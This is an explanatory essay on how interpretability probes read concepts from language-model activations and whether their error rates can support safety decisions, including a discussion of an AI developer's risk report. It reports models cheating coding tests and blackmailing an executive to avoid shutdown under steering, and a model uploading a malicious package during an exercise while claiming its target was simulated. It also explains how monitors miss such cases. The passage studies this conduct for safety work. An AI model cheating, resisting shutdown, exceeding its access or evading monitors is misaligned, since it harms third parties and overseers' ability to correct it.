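# Can interpretability tools be reliable enough for AI safety decisions?

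## How concepts are read from a language model's activations

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network. The developers of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, choose its training data and training procedure, but they do not write the rules that the finished model follows and mostly do not know them. Testing a model from the outside shows only how it behaves on the inputs the testers thought of. Such tests can confirm that a dangerous ability is present but cannot confirm that it is absent, and they can miss an intention that leaves no trace in the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists these two limits among the main reasons for studying a model's internals.

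Researchers read concepts from a model's activations in two ways, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) calls reverse engineering and concept-based interpretability. Reverse engineers break the network into parts and try to work out what each part does. Researchers using the concept-based approach start from a human concept, such as deception, and search for where the model encodes it. Much of the work in both approaches relies on the claim that models store a concept as a direction in a space of numbers. Whether a developer can base a safety decision on such a tool, such as releasing a model or blocking a user, depends a good deal on how far that claim holds.

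### From text to activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, often thousands long, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The list it computes for one token at one layer is called an activation.

Each layer has two main parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so that the list for "it" can pick up something from the noun that "it" stands for. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms each token's list on its own. Both parts add their results to the existing list instead of replacing it:

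new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output

The running total is called the residual stream. It is a convenient place to take measurements because whatever an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless something cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the total into probabilities for the next token.

Each number in the list comes from one unit of the network, called a neuron. Researchers found that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so they looked for concepts in combinations of numbers instead of individual ones.

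### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a direction, a fixed vector in the space of activations, and that the concept's strength is how far the activation extends along that direction. If a model has a direction for furriness, an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), text about a cat should produce activations that extend far along it, and text about a brick should not. For a direction u of length one and an activation x, the strength is the dot product u·x, calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results.

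In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that in the word vectors of an early language network, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed step led from male to female. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, later solved 75% of such analogies on the usual test but fewer than 30% on a larger one.

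A space with a thousand dimensions has room for at most a thousand directions that are all at exact right angles to each other, and a model trained on much of the internet presumably needs more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent the extra concepts by using directions that are only nearly at right angles, which are plentiful in high-dimensional spaces. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows mathematically that the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if a simple linear readout must be able to recover each one.

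The price is interference. If an activation is a sum of concepts, x = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + …, then measuring along u₁ gives

u₁·x = a₁ + a₂(u₁·u₂) + …

and the leftover terms vanish only when the directions are exactly perpendicular. A reading for one concept therefore carries faint traces of others. Sparse autoencoders, which try to recover a whole dictionary of directions at once, start from this picture. It is still a hypothesis for large models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons with several unrelated meanings do not prove it, since Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that such neurons can arise even when a network has room to spare.

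### Finding a direction from examples

The simplest method is the difference in means. Researchers average the model's activations on text where the concept is present, do the same for text where it is absent, and subtract one average from the other.

Suppose activations had only three numbers, and the average activation was (2, 1, 0) for inputs with the concept and (0, 1, 0) for inputs without it. The difference is (2, 0, 0), which points along the first axis. The averages are at 2 and 0 on that axis, so a detector can use the midpoint, 1, as its cut-off. A new activation of (1.5, 3, 0) projects to 1.5, which is above the cut-off, so the detector flags the concept as present. The second number, 3, is far from the 1 in both averages, but it has no effect on the result. Differences at right angles to the detector's direction don't affect its output, even when they are signs that the input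 is unlike the examples used to build the detector.

A linear probe is the general form of the same device. It computes

score = w·x + b

where w is a list of weights and b a constant, and it flags any activation whose score is above zero. Here w = (1, 0, 0) and b = −1, and the new activation scores 0.5. Researchers often fit w and b by logistic regression instead, which adjusts them until the scores separate the labelled examples as well as possible. That can produce a different direction from the difference in means, but it still comes down to one direction and one cut-off.

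Suppose that every positive example was formal prose and every negative example was casual. The gap of 2 between the averages then combines the effects of the concept and formality, and the data can't be used to separate them. If the concept contributes 0.5 and formality 1.5, the probe would flag a harmless formal letter, which scores 1.5, and miss a casual message containing the concept, which scores 0.5. On test data with the same flaw, the probe would still appear very accurate.

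In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic had the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions, about characters who felt that emotion. To get a direction for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations on its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. The resulting directions sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the team ran the model on emotionally neutral text, found the directions along which activations varied most, and removed those components from the emotion directions. They also tested a message about taking Tylenol, changing only the number of milligrams, and found that the readings followed the danger of the dose rather than the wording. They still expect some confounds to remain.

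### Steering, and the gap between decoding and use

A probe shows that a direction in a model's activations correlates with a concept. To test whether the direction also influences the model's behaviour, researchers steer the model by adding or subtracting a multiple of the direction while it runs, then check whether its behaviour changes.

Sofroniew and colleagues pushed Claude's activations towards or away from the direction for "desperate" while it worked on coding tasks. No honest solution could pass the tests, so Claude could either admit defeat or cheat. It cheated about 5% of the time when pushed away from desperation by a tenth of the typical size of an activation, and about 70% of the time when pushed equally far towards it. In a separate scenario, Claude could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. With pushes half as large, it did so 72% of the time when pushed towards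 desperation and never when pushed away from it. Some of the transcripts in which added desperation led to cheating contained no visible sign of desperation, which explains much of the safety interest in these methods.

Steering a model too strongly can degrade its text, and stronger steering doesn't always have a larger effect. Adding a little anger made a model blackmail an executive more often, but adding more made it do so less often, apparently because the angrier model exposed the executive's affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. Steering may also push activations to values they never reach in normal operation. A successful steering experiment therefore shows that a direction can change behaviour, but is weaker evidence that it does so in normal operation.

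Still, the test matters, because an activation can contain information that doesn't affect the model's output. Lee and colleagues separate two claims that researchers often conflate. The first, formation, is that a simple readout can recover the concept from the activation. The second, use, is that changing that part of the activation changes the output in the corresponding way. A probe's 99% accuracy is evidence for formation but not for use.

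Using a concept's direction in a model's activations to predict the model's behaviour requires three assumptions, any of which can be false even if the other two are true: the concept has only one direction, the direction means the same thing in every context, and the model's behaviour depends on that direction.

### One concept, one direction

Many concepts seem to lie along a line. Lee and colleagues list positive findings for the sentiment of film reviews, truthfulness, refusal, political leaning, and the latitude and longitude of places. Sometimes researchers find the line only when they look for the right concept. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes on a small model that had learned the board game Othello from game records. Probes that classified stones as black or white reached 62–75% accuracy, while those that classified them as "mine" or "yours" reached 99%. A probe's low accuracy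 may therefore mean only that the researcher tested for a different concept from the one the model uses.

Other concepts lie on curves. Days of the week form a circle in the models that Engels and colleagues examined, and numbers in addition problems form a spiral. Some relations show no linear form. In two models, researchers found a linear form for pairs that often occur together in the training data, such as country and capital, but not for rarer pairs, such as company and chief executive.

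A linear probe can predict a quantity almost perfectly even when the model doesn't represent that quantity along a straight line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text, which it needs to break lines in the right place. A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is a perfect fit, but the average activations for each count from 1 to 150 traced a twisting curve through six dimensions. When the team replaced the activation's position on that curve with the position for a different count, the model broke the line in a different place.

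Refusal, a concept more closely tied to safety, is also more complex than it first appeared. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that eleven kinds of refusal have measurably different directions, with refusals on safety grounds grouped apart from those where the model lacks an ability or the request is unclear. Yet steering along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. A single direction may therefore be good enough to steer a model towards refusal but poor at detecting a kind of refusal missing from the examples used to find it.

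Developers can check in advance whether steering is likely to be unreliable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) tested steering on 36 behaviours in Llama 2, an older open model. Steering worked on average, but its effect varied widely between behaviours and between prompts. It was more reliable when activations with and without the behaviour separated cleanly along the steering direction, and when the example pairs used to find that direction gave similar directions. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction is a bad approximation of how the model represents the behaviour.

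Some concepts are directions in a model's activations, but not all are, and knowing this gives almost no guidance about whether the next concept will be one. Lee and colleagues propose that researchers claim linearity only for a named model, layer, concept and dataset. This standard is awkward for anyone who wants to reuse a probe, since linearity has to be tested again for every new model, but the evidence does not support a looser one.

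### The same meaning in every context

Recent evidence is more worrying. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then told the model that it was opposite day and showed it a couple of reversed answers. On new questions, the probe scored the false answers as more factual than the true ones.

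An obvious explanation is that the probe had never measured factuality. In its training data, the true answer was also the one a well-behaved assistant would give, a subtler version of the formality problem. The team therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data and found a direction that still separated true from false on opposite day. They then replayed longer conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and one in which it comes to claim spiritual powers and godhood. The probe still separated true from false on general science questions, but its readings flipped on questions about the conversation's topic. When two copies of a model argued about consciousness, the readings swung back and forth with each speaker's turn.

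The flip was strong in the 27-billion-parameter model, weaker in the 12-billion version and nearly absent at 4 billion. It was also much weaker after a story that was plainly fiction. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role play, in which the activations reorganise to suit the part the model is playing. They tested only a small set of conversations, and the improved direction may still partly track the answer that fits the role. A lie detector affected by this flip would have passed the false claims in the conversations where someone needed to catch them.

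Some directions are more stable. The emotion directions in Claude came from short stories, but activity along the "desperate" direction also rose as the model repeatedly failed tests in a coding task, and fell when its hack worked. The emotion directions also gave broadly similar patterns before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Emotions may be an easier case than truth, because whether a situation is desperate does not depend on which side of an argument the model has taken. Together, the two sets of results suggest that a direction can stay accurate across very different subjects but fail when the model takes on a role, which is the change most likely to occur in a deceptive or manipulated model.

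### Behaviour that depends on the direction

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, give the clearest example of a model holding information that it barely relies on. They trained tiny two-layer models to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could recover the nesting depth and the distance to the matching bracket, but erasing the directions that encoded this information hardly changed accuracy. Cutting the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for a random link. Further tests suggested that the erased information plays some part in setting up that link, so it is not entirely unused. The task also depends on finding one matching token, which may favour this result.

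In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to a real monitor. They applied a published truth probe to the open model Gemma 2 9B, which had been instructed to answer true/false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into 16,384 components, then ranked these by how closely each aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 22 components were in the top 200 of both lists. Removing components that were on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing components that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

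The gap is real, but those figures overstate it. When the team chose the components on one half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the shared components flipped 12% of answers and the probe-only components flipped 8.5%. Nearly all the flips went from "true" to "false" regardless of whether the statement was true, so they did not make the model honest.

Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports an example in a vision model that counts objects. Swapping some parts of the middle layers changed the model's answer, even though probes could recover little about the count there. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well from parts that no longer affected the answer, so a search guided by probe accuracy alone would have picked the wrong layer.

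Some uses of a probe require it to read a cause of the model's behaviour, while others need only a correlate. A probe that merely correlates with lying can still catch lies for as long as the correlation lasts. But nothing in the model's workings ensures that it will last, and further training or a new kind of prompt can break it while the model continues to lie. A developer who wants to suppress a behaviour by removing a direction, or to cite a reading as the reason a model acted as it did, needs evidence that what the probe reads causes the behaviour. So far, researchers have had to establish this separately for each model and concept.

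## What a safety decision demands of a detection tool

The accuracy a detector needs depends on what people do with its output. A probe whose alarms are mostly false can still help a researcher looking for ideas, but it would be unacceptable as a filter that cuts users off. Developers use detection tools to suggest leads to an investigator, to sort transcripts for review, to block actions automatically, and to support a claim that a model is safe to release, and an error has different consequences in each case.

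### What an error costs

An investigator following leads can tolerate many errors, because a false lead only wastes some time and a missed one matters little if there are other ways to find the same thing. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said the exercises had no internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's analysis of the model's activations gave weak evidence that some of these statements were inconsistent with its internal state or overstated its confidence. The investigators also reran the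 model from various points in the transcript, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the target was real. The model mostly continued until the evidence was unambiguous. Because these reruns provided the main evidence, the investigators could use the activation analysis without first knowing its error rate.

A tool that sorts transcripts has less room for error, because nobody looks at the ones it passes over. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which included the fourth. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. These searches used text, not activations, but with a probe, too, a false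 alarm would take up a reviewer's time and a miss would usually be final.

When a tool blocks actions automatically, its false alarms block people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes this problem in a reply to a critic, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wants its safeguards against biological weapons to miss almost nothing, so they also block a significant amount of legitimate work, even after months of improvement. Amodei writes that biologists joke about how restrictive the safeguards are and that competitors use this to win customers. He still thinks the tradeoff is worthwhile for bioweapons. It might not be worthwhile for milder kinds of misuse.

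To support a claim that a model is safe to release, the developer relies on the tool finding nothing. This is evidence of absence, and its strength depends on how likely the tool was to find the fault if the fault was there. Let p be the chance, before the test, that the model has the fault, m the chance that the tool misses it, and f the chance that the tool flags a sound model. After a clean result,

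chance of a fault = p·m / (p·m + (1 − p)(1 − f))

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being faulty before testing, and the tool wrongly flags 1% of sound models. If the tool misses one faulty model in ten, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault to about 1%. If it misses half of them, the chance is still about 5%. If nobody knows how often the tool misses faulty models, we can't calculate the chance of a fault after a clean result.

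The miss rate is also the hardest of these quantities to learn from experience. Reviewers see false alarms, and users complain when a filter wrongly blocks them, but a fault the tool missed can go unnoticed until it causes harm.

### Recall, precision and the base rate

A detector's recall is the share of real cases it catches, so its miss rate is one minus recall. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged cases that are real. The base rate is how common real cases are in the material searched.

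Researchers can measure recall on harmful examples alone and the false positive rate on harmless examples alone, in whatever numbers they happen to have. Precision also depends on the mix:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

A detector with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. If it checks a million actions by an AI agent and 1 in 10,000 is harmful, it catches 99 of the 100 harmful actions. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999. Of about 10,100 alarms, 99 are real, so precision is about 1%. The same detector's precision would be very different at other base rates.

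| Base rate | Harmful actions in a million | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 500,000 | 495,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | about 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% |

The top row resembles a typical research test, with similar numbers of positive and negative examples. The lower rows are closer to what a developer faces in use. For half of the alarms to be real at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.01%, a hundredth of its current rate.

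Whether 1% precision is acceptable again depends on the use. It may be a good result for sorting, because the detector has cut a million actions to about 10,100 while missing only one harmful action. People could review those 10,100 in about 840 hours at five minutes each, and a language model could do it much faster. An automatic block with the same error rates would stop about a hundred harmless actions for every harmful one.

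The base rate of serious misconduct can be far lower than in this example. Anthropic's four incidents consisted of seven model runs, or about one in 69 million of the transcripts in the wide search and one in 1.3 million of those the first scan flagged. These numbers indicate roughly how much harmless material surrounds each case, but they don't give the first scan's false positive rate, because that scan looked for internet access and not for wrongdoing.

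### What AUROC leaves out

A probe produces a score, and the developer chooses the cut-off above which the probe raises an alarm. A higher cut-off gives fewer false alarms but catches fewer harmful cases. Researchers plot recall against the false positive rate for every cut-off to get the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. They usually summarise the curve by the area under it, the AUROC. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

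AUROC depends on neither the base rate nor the cut-off that the developer will use. Suppose detector A scores 1% of harmless actions above every harmful one and the other 99% below every harmful one. Detector B scores 1% of harmful actions below every harmless one and the other 99% above every harmless one. Both have an AUROC of 0.99. On the million actions above, B can catch 99 of the 100 harmful actions with no false alarms, while A has to flag 9,999 harmless actions before it catches any harmful ones.

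AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0 to 100%. If a developer can tolerate a rate of only 0.01%, a detector that catches nothing at or below that rate could still have an AUROC of 0.9999. Recall at a false positive rate the developer can tolerate is more useful. AUROC is a reasonable way to compare probes during development, but it doesn't show whether a probe is ready to be used to block users.

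### How many clean tests are enough

A detector that catches every harmful example in a test could still have a true miss rate well above zero, especially if the test was small. Surgeons have the same problem with a new technique that has not yet caused a complication. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) remind them of a rule the statistician Hanley published in 1983. If none of n patients had a complication, one can be 95% confident that the chance of one is at most 3/n.

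The rule of three, as statisticians call it, follows from a short calculation. If the detector misses a share m of harmful cases, the chance that it misses none of n independent ones is (1 − m)ⁿ. The upper limit for m is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − m) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small m, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, which gives m ≈ 3/n. If a tool catches all 30 cases in a test, the upper limit on its miss rate is therefore about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 cases with no misses. The approximation slightly overstates the limit for small tests. With ten cases it gives 30%, while the exact figure is 26%. A single miss in 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

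The same rule applies to false alarms. To show that a detector's false positive rate is at most 0.01%, as the example above required, a developer needs about 30,000 harmless cases without one alarm. A developer can easily collect that many harmless cases, but not that many real examples of a model scheming against its developer.

A developer can measure how often a probe misses a lie by counting lies, but measuring how often a whole audit misses a misaligned model requires counting models. By the rule of three, an audit would have to expose 30 misaligned models out of 30 to bound its miss rate at 10%, and researchers would probably have to make most of those models themselves. The rule assumes independent cases, so 300 rewordings of one lie provide much less evidence than 300 independent lies. The bound also applies only to the kind of case tested. If a detector catches every model trained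 to lie about its instructions, that result puts no upper bound on how often it misses models that came to lie in some other way.

Even when its conditions hold, the bound leaves out anything the developer already knew. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, prefer a Bayesian calculation, which uses the test results to update a prior (a distribution over the possible miss rates). They argue that the prior should contain real information, because priors meant to express ignorance can give different results. After 300 clean tests, for example, the expected miss rate is 0.33% under a prior that treats every miss rate as equally likely, but 0.17% under the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for expressing ignorance.

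Winkler and colleagues also warn that using the upper limit as a cautious estimate can backfire in later calculations. Suppose one monitor has passed 300 tests without a miss and another has passed 30. Their upper limits are 1% and 10%, and a developer who treated these as the miss rates might discard the second monitor as ten times worse, even though neither missed anything in testing. For interpretability tools, prior evidence can move the estimate in either direction. A good record on earlier versions of a model is a reason to expect fewer misses. Lampinen and colleagues found that a truth probe's readings flipped during role play, which is a reason to expect more misses in such conversations.

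Recall also limits what a developer can conclude from a long period without incidents. If a monitor with recall r flags none of n independent transcripts, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of harmful transcripts is about 3/(r·n). With a million unflagged transcripts, the limit is about 3 in a million if the monitor catches every harmful transcript, and 6 in a million if it catches half. If r could be close to zero, for instance because the model can evade the monitor, no number of unflagged transcripts sets a useful limit.

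### What a second detector adds

Developers rarely rely on one detector. Suppose a probe misses 10% of harmful cases, a monitor that reads the model's text misses 20%, and the developer investigates whenever either raises an alarm. If their errors are independent, together they miss only 2% of harmful cases (10% × 20%). If the text monitor also misses every case the probe misses, together they miss 10%, the same as the probe alone.

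Most real pairs probably fall somewhere between. With miss rates m₁ and m₂ and a correlation ρ between the errors,

both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

which here comes to 2% + 12% × ρ. A correlation of only 0.25 raises the joint miss rate from 2% to 5%.

Adding a detector in this way also adds its false alarms. Acting only when both detectors flag an action reduces false alarms but increases misses. In the example with a million actions, a second check with the same error rates would leave 98 catches and about 100 false alarms if its errors were independent of the first's, raising precision from 1% to about 50%. If both detectors flagged the same harmless actions, the second check would not remove any false alarms.

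In one of Anthropic's incidents, a second reader of the same text gave little protection because the readers' errors were correlated. Afterwards, the company tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning to detect sabotage and reckless behaviour. The monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the target as simulated and the harm as not real. Anthropic's staff had made much the same mistake. In July they reported that Claude appeared to have attacked real systems because it thought they were part of the simulation, and in September they wrote that they should not have made such strong claims from the model's own statements.

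A probe reads activations, so it may fail on different cases from a text monitor, which is a good reason to add one. But their failures may still overlap. If a model has in some sense convinced itself that its target is simulated, both its text and its activations may look harmless. If developers use a language model to label a probe's training examples from their text, the probe can learn that model's mistakes. Developers can measure the overlap by running both detectors on the same known cases and counting how often they fail together. Among 300 harmful cases, the probe and text monitor above would both miss about 6 if their errors were independent and 30 if they overlapped completely.

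### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 is an example of the most demanding use, since it argues that the company's current models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It covers developments up to 15 July 2026 and concentrates on Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally. Its section on misalignment considers the risk that a model with extensive access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions, making serious harm more likely later. The model could, for example, alter the results of safety research. The report lists eight pathways to such harm, including hidden backdoors in code and a model copying itself to outside computers.

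*Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a long commentary on Anthropic's risk report, quotes the report's definition of misalignment. A computation inside the model is misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. The definition applies whether or not anyone can observe the computation. Anthropic adds that fully understanding a computation might take "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist". The company therefore has to argue that misalignment is absent when it can't yet measure it directly.

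It divides the risk into harm from known misalignment, from unknown misalignment that is pervasive, and from unknown misalignment that depends on context. Pervasive misalignment appears over a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only under conditions narrow enough that tests could plausibly miss it. For each kind, the risk is the chance that it exists, times the harm it would cause, times the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Eight claims estimate these terms, mostly in words instead of numbers.

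| Claim | Subject | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong covert capabilities in the models | Unlikely |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| 3 | Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment | Low |
| 5 | Successful mitigation of catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
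| 6 | Successful mitigation of catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7 | Coverage of the possible threats | Sufficient |
| 8 | Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment | Low |

Claim 1 does not correspond to any term in the calculation, but Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if it were false. Covert capabilities are a model's ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. The evidence against them is that the models do badly in tests of hidden reasoning, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and misbehaving selectively. In the terms used above, Claim 1 is a claim about recall, namely that Anthropic would probably see signs if a model did something seriously wrong. Unless that is true, the absence of signs is only weak evidence that a model has done nothing seriously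 wrong.

Anthropic gives four arguments for Claim 3. Earlier Claude models, trained in similar ways, showed no severe pervasive misalignment (3.1). When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the results were not subtle (3.2). The particular training that Mythos 5 and Model 2 received is somewhat unlikely to have produced severe pervasive misalignment (3.3). And the alignment assessment, a collection of tests and audits, did not find any (3.4). Anthropic concludes from each argument that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and combines them to reach "very unlikely". Combining them is sound to the extent that they would fail independently. But 3.1 and 3.4 both assume that Anthropic would have noticed severe misalignment, so a model good at concealment would defeat both.

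Under Claim 3.4, the alignment assessment uses evidence from the models' internals mainly to answer the objection that Claude may behave well because it recognises a test. Good behaviour of that kind is poor evidence of how Claude behaves elsewhere. Anthropic maintains that test awareness only partly undermines the assessment. Some of the evidence for this comes from natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text and can show signs of awareness that the model has not written down. Mowshowitz finds "some reassurance" in this evidence but doubts the conclusion.

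Interpretability has modest formal weight in the August argument. None of the eight claims is about interpretability as such, and neither are any of the four arguments for Claim 3. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026, too, "exploratory interpretability investigations" were only one of several lines of evidence. Without any evidence from model internals, Anthropic would still have its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately misaligned ones and its analysis of the training process to support the August argument.

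The internal evidence probably matters more in practice, because it helps to determine how much the behavioural tests are worth. A model that recognised every test could pass them all, so running more tests would not help. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations the possibility that test awareness is more common than it believes. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* notes that the company admits its methods for measuring awareness are imperfect. Mowshowitz argues that test awareness would undermine the assessment most if the model were dangerously misaligned. A low rate of awareness in well-behaved models is therefore weak evidence about dangerously misaligned ones, which the assessment is meant to catch.

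METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, raised a related problem with Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report. METR argued that Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing a significant amount of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without this becoming obvious in the evaluations. It still considered this unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited capabilities, though the second reason gets weaker with each generation of models.

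Anthropic writes that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that in the cybersecurity incidents. When Anthropic recreated one of the situations that led to this behaviour, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. The auditors had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. Reading activations better during the existing tests might not have helped, because none of those tests created this situation.

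Claim 3 still holds despite these incidents, because the models stuck to their assigned task and didn't try to hide what they were doing. Anthropic counts the incidents as severe cases of faults it already knew about. They do more damage to Claims 4 and 5, which concern misbehaviour in particular contexts and the chance of catching it. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic ran about 141,000 exercises with unintended internet access and noticed nothing until a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face prompted a review. The objection to Claim 6 is that pervasive misalignment that has escaped detection is also likely to escape mitigation.

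In April 2026 Anthropic rated the overall risk from its Mythos Preview model as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Mowshowitz writes that the August claims, taken at face value, still imply a very low risk from the kinds of misalignment covered, and that Anthropic raised its rating to "low" to allow for being wrong. In a later document on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incident disclosures. The final rating came from a judgement about how far to trust the whole argument, rather than from any detector's measured error rate.

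Outsiders have had little chance to check the evidence for that judgement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, and call it relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. In Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk is low. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its reasoning but could not measure how often any of the tools behind it miss problems.

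## Probes for lying and for cheating

To measure how often a detector misses lying or cheating, researchers need cases where they already know the right answer. For cheating, they can often find these cases in the record of an AI agent's actions, which shows, for example, whether the agent opened the answer key. Lying is harder to confirm because it depends on what the model believed, which researchers can't simply look up. A model that says something false may be mistaken or playing a part.

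Researchers have built linear probes for both lying and cheating. Other groups have tested the probes for lying much more thoroughly, and most of their results are discouraging.

### Apollo's deception probe

The best-known probe for lying comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues present it in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), using Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), Apollo's team made each training pair by placing the same true statement of fact after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest. The team recorded activations at every token of the statement except the last five, and fitted a logistic regression to tell the two conditions apart. The probe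 scores each token of a new response, and the average is the response's overall score.

Because the statement is the same in both halves of a pair, the probe can't succeed by recognising particular words in it. But the training data contains no lies, because the model is repeating a true sentence even when its instructions are to be dishonest.

The test scenarios were more realistic. In one, the model plays a trading bot called Alpha, which receives an inside tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information, and it can confess or lie. Another set consists of short role-plays. For tests of this kind, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for the probe, with 95–99% of deceptive responses caught at a 1% false positive rate.

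That is close to the detector in the earlier example, where about 99% of alarms were false when 1 action in 10,000 was harmful. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt the probe at the UK's AI Security Institute and set its cut-off so that it flagged 1% of responses to Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests. This cut-off controls how often the probe flags ordinary chat, but does not guarantee that the rate would stay at 1% for an honest trading bot being questioned by its boss.

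Cooney and colleagues could reproduce Apollo's published recall only by copying what looks like a mistake in its code. As described, the method averages the token scores within each harmless response and sets the cut-off so that 1% of responses exceed it. The released code instead set the cut-off using the pooled tokens of all the responses, so long responses counted for more. With the cut-off corrected, recall on the role-play scenarios (the share of lies caught) fell from 96% to 73.2%, even though the probe's direction was unchanged. Apollo's team had warned that the cut-off was unstable and that a small change, such as reading a different layer, could greatly change recall.

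### Detecting lies or detecting instructions

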